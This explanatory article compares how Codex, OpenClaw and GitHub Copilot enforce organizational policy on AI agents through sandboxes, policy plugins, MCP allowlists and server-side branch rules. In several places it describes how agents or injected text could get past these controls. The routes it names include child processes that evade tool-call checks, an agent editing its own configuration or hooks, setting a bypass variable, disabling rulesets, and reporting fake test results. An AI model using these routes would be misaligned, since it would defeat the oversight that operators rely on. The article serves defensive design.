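| Windows, "unelevated" mode | A restricted version of the user's own access token | Windows makes a second check before it allows a write |
| Windows, "elevated" mode | Separate accounts with few rights, plus firewall rules | Windows treats the command as coming from a different user |

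On Windows, every process carries a token that identifies its user and groups. OpenAI explains that Windows lets a program create identifiers that belong to no real user, and that Codex uses some of these for its sandbox. In the unelevated mode, a write must pass both the normal check on the user's rights and a second check on the sandbox's identifiers. The agent's command therefore cannot change even a file the developer owns unless the file's access list also grants write access to one of the sandbox's identifiers.

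OpenAI prefers the elevated mode and treats the other as a fallback. InfoQ (2026) reports that setup creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and runs the agent's commands under them. Firewall rules can then restrict the commands' network access without affecting the developer's own.

Codex gained a third Windows sandbox option, called MXC, in 2026. An organization can restrict which Windows sandboxes its users may choose, but Navigara lists a change that applies this restriction only to the two older modes. MXC may well be as strong as the others, but an administrator who thought the policy permitted only one kind of sandbox would be wrong after the update.

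Blocking the whole network is simpler than permitting a few sites. The kernel can block every connection, but it identifies destinations by numerical address, while administrators write policies with domain names. Codex therefore sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a program that checks the name of each destination. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker who controls a domain's address records may be able to defeat this check by pointing the name to a different address after Codex has approved it. OpenAI recommends additional, lower-level network controls for organizations concerned about this. The proxy is off by default, so a user who turns on network access without it gives the agent's commands unrestricted access.

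### Why checks in the agent's program miss child processes

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues that agents need limits at the operating system level. The company's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, published the guidance in January 2026. It focuses mainly on prompt injection.

The agent's program can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot monitor what the resulting process does. For example, if a rule allows the agent to run a project's tests, the program will allow the test command. The tests might then start a script from the repository that sends a file to an unknown server. That transfer never appears as a tool call, so the program cannot check it against any rule. NVIDIA says attackers often use this kind of indirection, in which a permitted tool calls a forbidden one.

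Running newly written code is a large part of a coding agent's job, so a company cannot avoid the problem by forbidding child processes. The sandbox covers the script as well as the test command, so the transfer fails. NVIDIA considers lists of forbidden commands largely redundant once such limits are in place, but still useful in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block connections to unapproved sites, writes outside the project folder, and writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. Codex's default sandbox blocks the first two.

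### Keeping the agent out of its own configuration

The third control is necessary because agents often run parts of their configuration outside the sandbox. These can include hooks and the command that launches a local MCP server (a program that offers the agent extra tools). If the agent can write to the settings for either, it can add a command that later runs with the user's full rights. This can happen even when the sandbox works correctly, because the settings are in a folder the agent is allowed to write to and the command runs outside the sandbox.

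Instruction files need the same protection, because text planted there will steer the agent in every later session. A harmful hook that the agent saves in a shared repository can also affect everyone who downloads the project.

NVIDIA wants the agent blocked from changing these files even when the user would approve the change. The user may edit them by hand, but the agent's program should not offer to do it for her, because people who see many prompts get used to approving them without reading. NVIDIA also rejects reusing a user's earlier approval, which conflicts with the session-wide approvals that OpenAI allows.

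Codex follows much of this advice. In its default mode, it can write to the project folder, but OpenAI says that three folders inside it stay read-only: `.codex` and `.agents`, which are for agents' own files, and `.git`, which holds the version control system's data and can hold scripts that run automatically. The sandbox also protects the user's main settings file, because it is outside the project. Li and colleagues saw Codex write to its own settings in a mode that removes the sandbox.

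The protection has two gaps. OpenAI describes it only for `.codex` and `.agents` folders that already exist. If the user approves running a command outside the sandbox, the read-only rule no longer applies to that command. NVIDIA wants to exclude this kind of exception.

A repository can also include its own settings file. Codex loads this file only if the user has marked the project as trusted. Even then, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores entries that would change the model provider, the server address or the destination for activity records. Without this restriction, a malicious project could send the user's conversations to a server the attacker chose.

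Organizations that write their own hooks also need to protect the scripts those hooks run. Requirements can force Codex to run a hook and can turn off every hook the organization did not supply. But OpenAI says Codex does not distribute the scripts, so the organization has to install them by other means. If it puts them in a folder the user can write to, the user can change what a hook does without changing the requirements.

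### Files the agent can still read on Windows

Codex's default sandbox limits writing more than reading. An administrator can add a requirement that forbids the agent from reading particular files. Codex then rules out full access for the session, because it needs the sandbox to enforce that requirement.

According to OpenAI, the list on native Windows covers reads by Codex's own file tools but not reads by shell processes. If a company forbids the agent to read a folder of customer exports, the file tool will refuse to open an export, but a shell command can print the same file. This is consistent with how the sandbox works in unelevated mode, where the restricted token adds a check on writes but not on reads.

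Even with the network turned off, the customer records leave the laptop, because Codex returns the command's output to the model as part of the conversation with OpenAI. This could also happen without an attack, for example if the agent tries the shell after the file tool denies access.

The company can instead run Codex in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, where the Linux sandbox applies. The policy would then be harder for the agent to get around but easier for the developer, who, as with Claude Code, could probably edit a policy file stored inside that Linux system. Removing the exports from the laptop is a better solution if the developer can work without them.

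### Hard against the agent, soft against the user

Neither a sandboxed command nor any process it starts can remove the sandbox's limits. The agent can get past these limits only through an approval, an exempted command, a helper that runs outside the sandbox or a flaw in the system that enforces it. Otherwise, the sandbox is hard enforcement against both the agent and an outsider who steers it.

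*ClawLess* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 published vulnerabilities in ten years for Docker, which isolates programs in containers. Five were of the highest severity. The paper attributes this weakness to Docker's dependence on the Linux kernel, and Codex's Linux sandbox also depends on that kernel. Lu and colleagues assume that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks and will eventually turn malicious, so their design puts a second, smaller kernel between the agent and the Linux kernel. They found only one published vulnerability in ten years for containers of that type. The design still assumes that the smaller kernel has no flaws, and they admit that flawless software does not exist in practice.

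The developer can run a command that the sandbox just refused by opening an ordinary terminal, without exploiting any flaw. Codex sets the kernel's limits on the agent's commands when it starts them, and those limits don't apply to commands she starts herself. Running the agent under separate Windows accounts makes no difference, because she still has her own account. OpenAI describes requirements as controls that users cannot override, which is accurate for the settings of an unmodified copy of Codex but not for everything else she can do on the laptop.

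Some legitimate setups also need the sandbox off. Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a container. When it doesn't, OpenAI recommends relying on the container for isolation and running Codex in it with full access. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. A company that uses such containers has to permit full access in them while forbidding it on laptops. If it uses host names to tell the two apart, a laptop with a name that matches the containers' can run the agent without a sandbox.

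## OpenClaw: policy plugins where the user is also the administrator

The person who uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, usually also sets its policy, whereas Claude Code and Codex let one person write the policy and another work under it. The OpenClaw user installs it on her own machine, connects it to her accounts, writes its settings and chooses its plugins. She can restrict the agent with plugins that check its tool calls against a policy, but she can always remove them.

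The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Users talk to the agent mainly through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can run commands, change files and send messages for them. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a central program called the Gateway holds the chat connections, settings and credentials. By default, it also runs the agent's commands on the machine it runs on, without a sandbox or approval prompts.

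### Whom OpenClaw trusts

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each Gateway serves a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can change the Gateway's settings or stored data counts as a trusted operator. People who may act against each other need separate Gateways, ideally under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines.

Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. If the owner lets a friend message an agent that can read the owner's files, the friend can ask the agent to read them. Strangers have less access because most chat channels reply to unknown senders with a pairing code instead of processing the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

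The project closes several kinds of security report without action. These include reports that planted text can steer the model, unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox, and reports that assume hostile users on a shared Gateway. OpenClaw also defends running commands without approval as an intentional choice for a trusted operator. If the operator turns approvals on, the project regards them as guardrails for the operator's own intentions, and it recommends sandboxing and separate machines for strong boundaries.

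This position makes sense for a personal assistant, since an owner who edits her own settings is not attacking anyone. But it does little to help a company that wants its employees to keep a policy plugin installed, because the program's makers intended users to be able to turn plugins off.

OpenClaw does not trust the model in the same way. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, May 2026) describes a high-severity flaw. The Gateway had a list of settings that the agent could not change, but the developers had introduced sensitive settings without adding them to the list. An agent steered by planted text could have changed how commands ran, where credentials went or what the operator's policy allowed, and the changes could have survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23 fixed the flaw by letting the agent change only a few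 listed settings. The operator can still change the blocked settings freely.

OpenClaw has since changed that tool so that it can no longer write settings. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the agent now requests such changes through a separate tool, and a person must approve them if the session runs in a restricted mode. In Full Access mode, permitted changes need no approval. An operator who wants to protect her settings from the agent should therefore use a restricted mode.

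### A tool call meets a policy plugin

OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes the `before_tool_call` hook, which lets a plugin check a tool call. The plugin receives the tool's name, its parameters and, if the Gateway can establish it, the identity of the person whose message started the run. It can block the call, change its parameters, ask for approval or do nothing.

*Clawthority*, a policy plugin in OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, applies rules to classes of action, so a rule about email can cover several tools with different names. When a user asks her agent to email an invoice to a supplier, the model proposes a call to an email tool, and the hook passes the call to Clawthority, which classifies it as outgoing email. If Clawthority doesn't recognize a tool, it classifies the call as an unknown sensitive action and forbids it.

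Clawthority's default mode allows any action it does not forbid. It would let the agent read an ordinary project file but would refuse a shell command. An email needs approval, so the plugin holds the call and sends the user a request through Telegram or Slack that shows the action and the recipient. The user's approval expires after two minutes by default. Clawthority ties it to a hash computed from the action, its target and its content. If the agent changes the recipient after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the plugin denies the call.

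Plugins can also use OpenClaw's own approval request, which pauses the run and fails closed. OpenClaw continues only if the user explicitly allows the call, and blocks it if she refuses, the request times out or no connected app can show her the question.

When several plugins check the same call, any of them can block it, and the others can't overrule the block. After one plugin asks the user to approve a call, the others can still block it but can't change its parameters. A plugin also can't override the sandbox or give the agent a tool that OpenClaw has withheld.

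OpenClaw also comes with a plugin named Policy, which OpenClaw's *Policy* describes as a way to compare the current settings with written requirements and report any differences. The plugin does not enforce tool calls, so an operator who relies on its name may wrongly think that it does.

### Asking the model to comply

Users can also write their rules as a skill, a folder of instructions that the agent loads. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) explains that OpenClaw puts the skill's text into the model's context before the first request. A safety skill that tells the model to ask before it deletes a file is therefore only a rule in a prompt, and no enforcement point stops the model from ignoring it. The same analysis found that OpenClaw did not cryptographically verify a skill's content during installation, so it would not detect altered instructions.

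ClawHub's *Freedom Preserving Protocol* comes as both a skill and a plugin. The skill gives the model five questions to consider before it acts. The plugin classifies each tool call. By default, it blocks commands that would send out a credential and asks for approval before a message goes to a third party.

Suppose a web page tells the agent to send the user's API key to an unknown server. The model may follow that instruction despite the skill's questions, but the plugin still blocks the resulting call if its classifier recognizes the key.

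The skill is still useful for judgments that a classifier cannot make. The plugin cannot distinguish a message that betrays a confidence from any other outgoing message, but the model might. The plugin's developers recommend using both the skill and the plugin.

The classifier can also miss things, because it looks for patterns in the tool's name and parameters. An unfamiliar tool name or encoded content may get past it, much as a reworded command can get past a text rule in Claude Code. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) surveyed OpenClaw defenses and found that most also rely on heuristics and give only partial protection. *ClawKeeper* (2026) adds an independent watcher to the skill and the plugin, so that its protection does not depend on either alone.

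### "Hard enforcement" with an off switch

On ClawHub, Clawthority's developers claim that the plugin provides "Hard enforcement" and cannot be bypassed, because it runs outside the model's loop. By contrast, the developers of the Freedom Preserving Protocol plugin write that "A malicious operator can disable it" with an ordinary OpenClaw command, and that their own principles require the plugin to obey.

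Both plugins intercept tool calls before they run, and the model cannot skip the hook by ignoring it. The operator can still remove either plugin because she controls the settings that load it, and Clawthority is no harder to remove than the other. Both descriptions can be right because Clawthority's developers are making a claim about the model, while the other description is about the operator.

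Even against the model, the claim holds only if the agent has no other way to disable the plugin. OpenClaw's commands normally run with the operator's rights, so a shell command could change the settings that load it. Clawthority prevents this by forbidding shell commands by default, which also removes much of what the agent can do. The Freedom Preserving Protocol allows more commands, but it requires approval for changes to the Gateway's configuration and blocks attempts to stop OpenClaw, as long as its classifier recognizes them.

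Clawthority's developers also recommend making the policy folder read-only for the account that runs the plugin. The operating system then protects the rules from the agent, but an operator who administers the machine can make the folder writable again. The policy file includes a checksum that detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits the rules can calculate a new checksum without a key.

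ClawHub's *Policy Engine* (2026) describes a plugin with a built-in emergency bypass that the operator turns on through an environment variable, a value set outside a program that the program reads when it runs. The bypass is useful if a bad rule locks the operator out, but an agent that can set the variable can also use it to get around the policy. The registry's security scan includes a warning to users to protect this variable.

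### How a plugin gets into the program

Plugins run in the same process as the Gateway, and OpenClaw tells users to treat them as trusted code. A policy plugin is therefore not isolated from other plugins. The order of the hooks determines which decision takes effect, but it does not stop a malicious plugin from interfering with the program it runs in. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) confirms that this trust includes a plugin's ability to run system commands.

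The operator is supposed to decide which plugins to trust. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026) describes a flaw that bypassed this decision. OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from a folder inside the current project, so a user who downloaded a malicious repository and started OpenClaw there would run the attacker's code. OpenClaw's maintainers treated this as a vulnerability because the user had never agreed to install the plugin.

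Another flaw affected plugins that the user did choose. Rapid7, a security company, reports that before version 2026.3.31, the operator saw a warning when a security scan failed but could still continue the installation.

According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the program has no built-in check to block dangerous code during installation. The operator can supply her own command to allow, warn about or block each plugin, and the installation stops if this command fails. This protects her from careless installations, but she controls the command and can change it.

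### enclawed and signed modules

Metere (2026) argues in *enclawed* that organizations with strict data rules cannot make OpenClaw safe through configuration alone. The proposal, first dated April 2026, is for a separately maintained version of the program, or fork, for users such as hospitals, banks and defense contractors.

Metere counted 78 OpenClaw modules that connect to outside services, including chat apps, cloud model providers and search engines. An administrator can turn them off, but an upgrade or a new plugin might accidentally turn one back on. The April version of enclawed deletes them from the source code, so that the unsafe state is "unreachable rather than merely unselected".

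Metere also argues that a policy plugin cannot secure the process that loads plugins, because that process also loads the policy plugin. The check therefore has to run before any plugin does. The original project is unlikely to adopt such limits because its users want an assistant that connects to many services, so Metere concludes that a fork is necessary.

When enclawed starts, it reads the policy and examines each module's manifest, a small file that describes the module. The organization chooses which signers to trust and sets a limit on how sensitive the data handled by their modules can be. In strict mode, enclawed rejects any module without a valid signature from a suitable signer. It then locks the list of signers until the program stops. Without this lock, a hostile module could add its own key to the list and approve other modules.

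In Metere's example, the signature covers a manifest that contains the module's name, version and capabilities, but no hash of its code. Based on this example, someone could change the code without invalidating the signature. An organization would need another check to confirm that the module it runs is the one the signer reviewed.

A later version of the paper also weakens the argument about deletion, because it puts the cloud modules back into the source code without signatures and relies on strict mode to reject them. An environment variable sets the mode when the program starts, and the default is a permissive mode that only warns about unsigned modules. In Metere's terms, the unsafe state is again unselected rather than unreachable, since whoever starts the program chooses the mode.

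The April version came with 204 tests, and the later one has 356, of which 261 check individual components and 95 imitate attacks. The attacks include forged signatures, prompt injection, and attempts to replace the trusted signers or get around the network limits. The software passed all the tests. During development, the tests exposed ten defects, including one that let other code replace the trusted signers after startup.

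However, the tests come from the project itself, and the full set runs in about a second, so they probably check the program's functions in isolation rather than a live agent. Metere's threat model also assumes that the user has the organization's highest trust level, and its listed attacks do not include a user starting the permissive mode. Passing the tests therefore provides evidence about defenses against hostile modules and outside input, but hardly any about defenses against a hostile operator.

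### Installing the original program

Suppose a company tells an employee to use enclawed in strict mode on a laptop she administers. She wants the agent to answer her on Telegram, which enclawed does not allow. She can install the original OpenClaw, connect it to Telegram and give it the same files. She doesn't have to forge a signature or unlock the list of signers, because enclawed isn't running.

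The deleted modules are unreachable in enclawed, but anyone who can install another program can still use them. Metere objects to relying on a configuration file because an operator can change it back. The same objection applies to relying on a particular program when the operator can replace it. If Metere is right that OpenClaw will not adopt these limits, a permissive substitute will remain available.

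The argument for enclawed is much stronger when the operator wants to follow the policy. She could easily enable a forbidden module by accident during an upgrade, but she is unlikely to install a different program that way. Strict mode also stops an unsigned module from loading, even if the agent has persuaded her to install it.

To stop the employee from switching programs, the company needs some of the controls that Metere leaves to it, such as a network limit enforced by the operating system. The network guard in enclawed covers requests from the program itself but, according to the April paper, misses those from child processes. A rule in the operating system could block Telegram for every program on the laptop, including the original OpenClaw. The employee must not be able to change that rule, so someone else has to administer the laptop.

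### Protection from the agent or from the operator

An operator who wants protection from her agent can keep her administrator rights, which she needs to repair a faulty rule or remove a plugin that blocks her work. She mainly has to keep the agent away from the same controls, and a sandbox does this better than a plugin alone. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with limits on files and network addresses. If the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, the sandbox intercepts the request and the operator decides whether to allow it. The agent cannot rewrite the policy with a shell command as long as the policy is stored outside the sandbox.

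An organization that wants protection from the operator has to stop her from being the administrator. It could run the Gateway itself and allow employees only to send messages to the agent. A policy plugin could then give administrators every tool and employees a short list, and OpenClaw publishes sample code for this. Employees could no longer remove the plugin through the settings. But OpenClaw describes different roles on one Gateway as guardrails for colleagues, and does not promise that they will work against adversaries.

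The company's Gateway also cannot control a copy of OpenClaw that the employee runs on a laptop she administers, so the company would still have to limit what that laptop can run or reach.

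## GitHub: a tool allowlist checked on the laptop and a branch rule checked on the server

GitHub stores companies' source code on its servers and makes Copilot, a coding assistant whose agents can run on a developer's laptop, so it can enforce a company's policy in both places. Copilot checks on the laptop whether the agent may use a particular MCP server, and GitHub's servers check whether a user or agent may change a particular branch of the code. A developer who controls her laptop can get around Copilot's check but not the one on GitHub's servers.

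### Approving a tool by its name

An MCP server might let an agent search a company's support tickets. The agent reaches some servers at a web address, and others are programs that Copilot starts on the laptop with a command from a configuration file. Companies have good reason to approve these servers in advance, because each one receives whatever the agent sends it.

GitHub's older method uses a registry, a catalogue of approved MCP servers that the company hosts. Under the default policy, the registry is only a recommendation. Under the stricter "Registry only" policy, Copilot blocks any server that is not listed.

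To apply the stricter policy, Copilot checks whether a server on the laptop matches one in the registry. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, the check compares only the server's name or ID, and users can bypass it by editing configuration files.

Suppose a company has approved a local server called "tickets". The developer's configuration file lists that name next to the command that starts the server. Copilot runs the command but checks only the name against the registry, so it would find "tickets" there whatever program the command started.

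A name is evidence of identity only if the restricted party cannot choose it. Here the developer writes the configuration file, so a match shows only that she used an approved name. Codex has the same problem when it selects a policy by host name.

The registry still helps a careless developer. If she installs an unapproved server in the usual way, it keeps its own name, so Copilot blocks it and shows her the reason. To get past the check, she would have to give it an approved server's name, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

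### Wider coverage, same weakness

GitHub knew about the weakness when it introduced the check in September 2025 in a test edition of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* described the ID-only check of local servers as "a known limitation". The company promised that, from October, Copilot would also compare commands, arguments and environment variables.

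GitHub brought the check to the ordinary edition of VS Code in November. According to GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, Copilot by then checked both the name and the address of a remote server but still only the name of a local one. GitHub advised companies with strict requirements to list only remote servers. In April 2026, GitHub also added the check to Copilot's command-line program, according to its *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists*.

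The check now applied to more developers, but GitHub seems never to have released the stricter matching of local servers. Its later documentation still gives name or ID as the only basis for a match and no longer mentions the address check for remote servers. GitHub now recommends a different method. The registry check is still a preview, and *MCP server usage in your company* lists it as "not prioritized for development".

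### Matching the address or the command

The newer method puts the list of approved servers in Copilot's managed settings, which an organization configures centrally, much as it does for Claude Code. GitHub released it in August 2026 for VS Code, the command-line program and the Copilot desktop app. An administrator can identify a server in three ways.

| What Copilot compares | What a match shows |
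|---|---|
| The server's name | The entry has an approved label |
| A remote server's address | Copilot will connect to an approved address |
| A local server's launch command, with every argument | Copilot will run an approved command |

Addresses and commands work better than names because Copilot also uses them to reach or start the server. If the developer changes an address to match the list, Copilot connects to the new address. She can change a name without changing which server Copilot uses, and GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes matching by name as a convenience, "not a security control".

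The same address can be written in different ways, so Copilot converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*. For example, it decodes percent-encoded letters, so "%65vil" becomes "evil". It also prevents a wildcard in the host name from matching part of the path.

VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes two more safeguards. The editor checks commands and addresses again after filling in any variables. If the list contains any rule about commands, a local server must match one of those rules, so an approved name is not enough.

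Even an exact command does not identify the code that will run. One entry in GitHub's sample list starts the latest version of a browser-control server. If the publisher releases a new version, the same command will start it, even if nobody at the company has reviewed it. The command also depends on programs already on the laptop, so someone who can replace those programs can change what it does.

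### What the newer list prevents

The list stops a developer from running an unapproved server she found online, even if she gives it an approved name. It also covers servers that a project defines in its own files. An outsider cannot add to the company's list by planting a server definition in a repository, nor can an agent do so by editing the configuration. According to VS Code's documentation, an edited entry must still match the managed rules.

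Administrators' mistakes mostly make the allowlist stricter. GitHub says that if Copilot cannot read or verify the configuration, it blocks the server. If a company delivers allowlists in several ways, a server must be on every list.

According to the documentation, administrators cannot use the list of forbidden servers to block GitHub's own, such as the one built into Copilot. For sessions in GitHub's cloud, the lists also do not apply to servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. To stop those servers, GitHub suggests blocking the network addresses they need in order to start.

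### Why the check is still client-side

Even when the list comes from GitHub, Copilot checks it on the laptop and starts local MCP servers there, so the list has the same weaknesses as Claude Code's server-managed settings. If a company instead distributes the settings as a file, they apply only to machines that receive the file, according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*.

Other agents would have to enforce the list themselves. Besides Copilot's agents, VS Code can run Claude and Codex agents, but it disables these by default when Copilot's managed settings apply, because they cannot enforce those settings. Since version 1.147, administrators can allow them again, though VS Code's documentation warns that such sessions run without Copilot's managed controls on MCP servers.

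Disabling the other agents in the editor stops a developer from using them there to avoid Copilot's allowlist, but she can still start Claude Code from a terminal, where the list has no effect. The list is therefore soft enforcement against her, like the other client-side policies. It works against the agent as long as the agent cannot change Copilot or its managed settings.

### A push from the laptop to the server

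The branch rule applies to the copy of the code that a team shares on GitHub. Developers record their changes with Git, a program that keeps a project's history, and each developer normally has her own copy of the project on her laptop. A branch is one line of the project's history. Teams often keep the code they intend to release on a branch called "main".

Suppose a company protects its main branch and requires a colleague to approve every change to it. A developer asks her agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the files and records the result as a commit, a saved set of changes. All of this happens on her laptop and needs no permission from GitHub.

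The agent then pushes the commit, which means Git sends it to GitHub and asks GitHub to add it to the main branch. Git supplies a credential that identifies the developer's account. GitHub checks the branch's rule, finds that nobody has approved the change, and refuses. The laptop shows an error that includes "Protected branch update failed". The commit still exists on the laptop, but the main branch on GitHub has not changed.

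The agent can still propose its fix by pushing the commit to a new branch and opening a pull request, a request to merge that branch into main. If a colleague approves, GitHub allows the merge.

GitHub bases its refusal on the account, the branch, the commits and the state of the review, regardless of which program sent the push. It would still refuse if the developer had deleted Claude Code's managed settings, removed a policy plugin from OpenClaw or typed the commands herself. She can alter every program on her laptop, but the shared branch is on GitHub's server, and only GitHub can change it.

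Branch protection also limits the damage from honest mistakes. It blocks branch deletion and force pushes by default, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. A force push replaces the branch's history and can remove work that other people depend on. With force pushes blocked, an agent can't resolve a conflict by overwriting the shared history.

### Git's local hooks and server hooks

Git itself has hooks, as coding agents do, and a team can use them to run the same check on the laptop, on the server or on both. On the laptop, a pre-commit hook can stop a commit before Git records it, and a pre-push hook can stop a push before Git sends anything.

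Git's documentation notes that Git does not copy local hooks when someone downloads a repository, so a new developer has none until she installs them. She can also skip the pre-commit hook with an ordinary command-line option. The documentation advises teams that want to enforce a policy to do so on the server.

On the server, a pre-receive hook runs just before the shared repository changes. If it reports a failure, Git updates none of the branches in the push. The update hook runs once for each branch and can reject one while accepting the others.

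An example in Git's documentation uses an update hook to require that every commit message refer to a work item and that each person change only certain folders. When a documentation writer pushes a change to the program's code, the server rejects the push with an error message that identifies the file she may not change.

The example then adds local hooks that run nearly the same checks. They warn developers early, because it is frustrating to finish work and only then learn that the server will reject it. A coding agent can benefit too, since it can correct a commit message before it tries to push.

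The local script takes the user's name from a variable on her own machine, which she can set to any value. The server can identify her from the key she used to connect. The local script also reads a copy of the access list that she can edit, while the original is on the server.

Companies that run GitHub on their own servers can use pre-receive hooks too. GitHub's *Working with pre-receive hooks* lists secrets in the code and changes to protected files as examples of what the hooks can block. The site administrator creates and removes the hooks, but can let repository administrators turn them on or off.

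### When the server relies on the laptop's word

A server-side rule is only as reliable as the information it checks. GitHub's rulesets are lists of rules that can cover many repositories. One such rule, mentioned in GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025), accepts commits only from email addresses that match a pattern. But Git takes the address from the developer's own settings, so she can choose any address she likes, just as she can choose any name for an MCP server.

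A rule that requires signed commits gives better evidence of who made a change, because signing requires a private key. But if the agent can use the developer's key, a valid signature does not show which of them made the change.

Test results can have a similar weakness. A company can require certain status checks, such as a run of the project's tests, to succeed before a merge. GitHub says that anyone with write access to the repository can set the result of any check. An agent with the developer's credential could therefore report that the tests passed when they didn't. Administrators can prevent this by accepting the result only from a particular app. GitHub also lets a merge proceed if a required check was skipped.

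A review is harder to fake because GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so the approval has to come from another account. An approval can still become outdated if the agent adds commits after the colleague has read the code. Companies can guard against this with two optional settings. One dismisses the approval when the changes differ from what the reviewer saw. The other requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person who pushed.

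GitHub has a further rule for Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's machines and opens pull requests under its own identity. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that whoever requested the pull request cannot approve it. Without this rule, a developer could ask the agent for a change and then approve it as if she were a second person.

### What the agent inherits with a login

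An agent on a developer's laptop often pushes with her login, so GitHub treats its actions as hers. If she can write to 40 repositories, the agent can write to all 40, even though it needs only one to fix a bug. It can also approve a colleague's pull request, and GitHub will count the approval as her review. An outsider who steers the agent can do the same.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, a November 2026 interview, Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax says an agent should not use a person's login. The agent could then reach everything the person can, and nobody could tell from the logs which of them had acted. He recommends giving the agent its own identity and having its requests also carry the identity of the person it is working for, so that it can do only what both are allowed to do.

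A narrowly scoped credential permits only the actions a task requires. For example, GitHub lets Copilot's cloud agent push to only one branch, either a new one for the task or the branch of the pull request where someone called it. The repository's branch protections also apply to the agent. Planted text could make the agent write bad code on its branch, but the agent could not use its credential to change main directly.

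Thakker makes a similar division for agents that manage infrastructure. These agents may propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as a human's change. For coding agents, he would allow commits to the agent's own branch and forbid merging. He wants version control to enforce the branch rule, so that it holds even if the agent gets around its command policy.

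Credentials can also be short-lived. If an agent leaks a token that expires in an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it. This benefit disappears if the agent's environment also contains a refresh token, because anyone who steals that can get new tokens after the first expires. Thakker calls a refresh token "a long-lived secret by another name". He also suggests tying a token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy does not work elsewhere.

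Expiry limits only how long an attacker can use the credential. A hijacked agent already has the token, and if the token gives it broad access, it can do plenty of harm within an hour. A short-lived token therefore still needs a narrow scope. Companies can also keep the credential on another machine and let the agent send requests through that machine.

On the laptop, a narrow credential helps only if the agent cannot find a broader one. Copilot's local sandbox can supply a GitHub token to the commands it runs, but administrators can turn this off. If they do, the agent can still edit and commit code, but the developer has to push it unless the agent finds another credential, such as a key file. Administrators can also block the sandbox's access to the macOS Keychain, where many programs store passwords.

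These limits are soft against the developer because she can give any agent her own login. The agent then gains only her rights on GitHub, so a branch rule that is hard against her is also hard against the agent.

### Administrators and exemptions

Whether the branch rule is hard against the developer depends on her role in the repository. By default, GitHub does not apply branch protection rules to the repository's administrators. A company can apply the rules to them as well, but this may not be enough because, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, people with permission to edit a ruleset can temporarily disable it.

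If the developer is an administrator and her agent uses her full login, the rule is soft against both of them, and the agent might disable it to finish its task. The company can prevent this by creating the ruleset for the whole organization, because repository administrators cannot then edit it from the repository's settings. This moves control of the rule one level up the chain that Saltzer and Schroeder described, to whoever administers the organization.

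Companies can also let particular people or programs bypass the rules. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) distinguishes the standard bypass, which requires a deliberate step and leaves prominent audit records, from a newer exemption, which skips the rules silently. GitHub intends the exemption for trusted automation that makes many changes, such as a program that moves repositories.

A senior developer on an exempt team may know when to push directly to main. Her agent has the same exemption but may not have the same judgment, and the exemption gives her no warning when the agent pushes to main. A company that exempts people as well as programs would do better with the standard bypass.

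In November 2025, Copilot's cloud agent could not sign commits, so GitHub disabled it in repositories that required signatures. GitHub then let administrators exempt the agent from selected rules. Since May 2026, according to GitHub (2026), administrators can also add individual users to a repository's bypass list, which is safer than exempting a whole team for one person.

An organization can also approve exceptions one at a time. When a rule restricts the content of a push, a developer can ask a designated group for permission to bypass it. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* says that the developer must remove the restricted content if the group refuses. The agent can prepare the push, but the group decides whether it goes through.

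Administrators may also relax a server-side control because it is slow. GitHub can run automated jobs, called workflows, when new code arrives, and these may have access to secrets. A person normally has to approve them before they run on the cloud agent's code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step so the agent's tests can start immediately. The developer and her agent cannot remove the approval step without administrator rights, but the company can choose to remove it to avoid the delay.

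### Permitted actions and local files

Even when GitHub applies its rules correctly, the branch rule does not stop the agent from misusing the developer's own rights. If she can create branches, the agent can push a file of customer records to a new one, where anyone with access to the repository can read it. It can also hide a harmful change in a long pull request that a tired colleague approves.

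Thakker describes agents on one engineer's cloud account that spent roughly $500,000 on infrastructure in about 36 hours. He does not say which controls were in place, but the account evidently had permission to spend that much. A spending limit might have stopped the agents, whereas checking the engineer's identity would not have.

GitHub also cannot block actions that don't go through its servers. Without touching the protected branch, the agent can read a local file, send its contents to a model provider, delete unpushed work, or upload the code to another company's server. GitHub can block an account from downloading a repository, but it has no control over the copy on the laptop after the download.

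For those actions, the company needs a control on the laptop or the network. Copilot's managed settings can block the agent from reading particular folders, but like the other client-side policies, they are soft against the developer.

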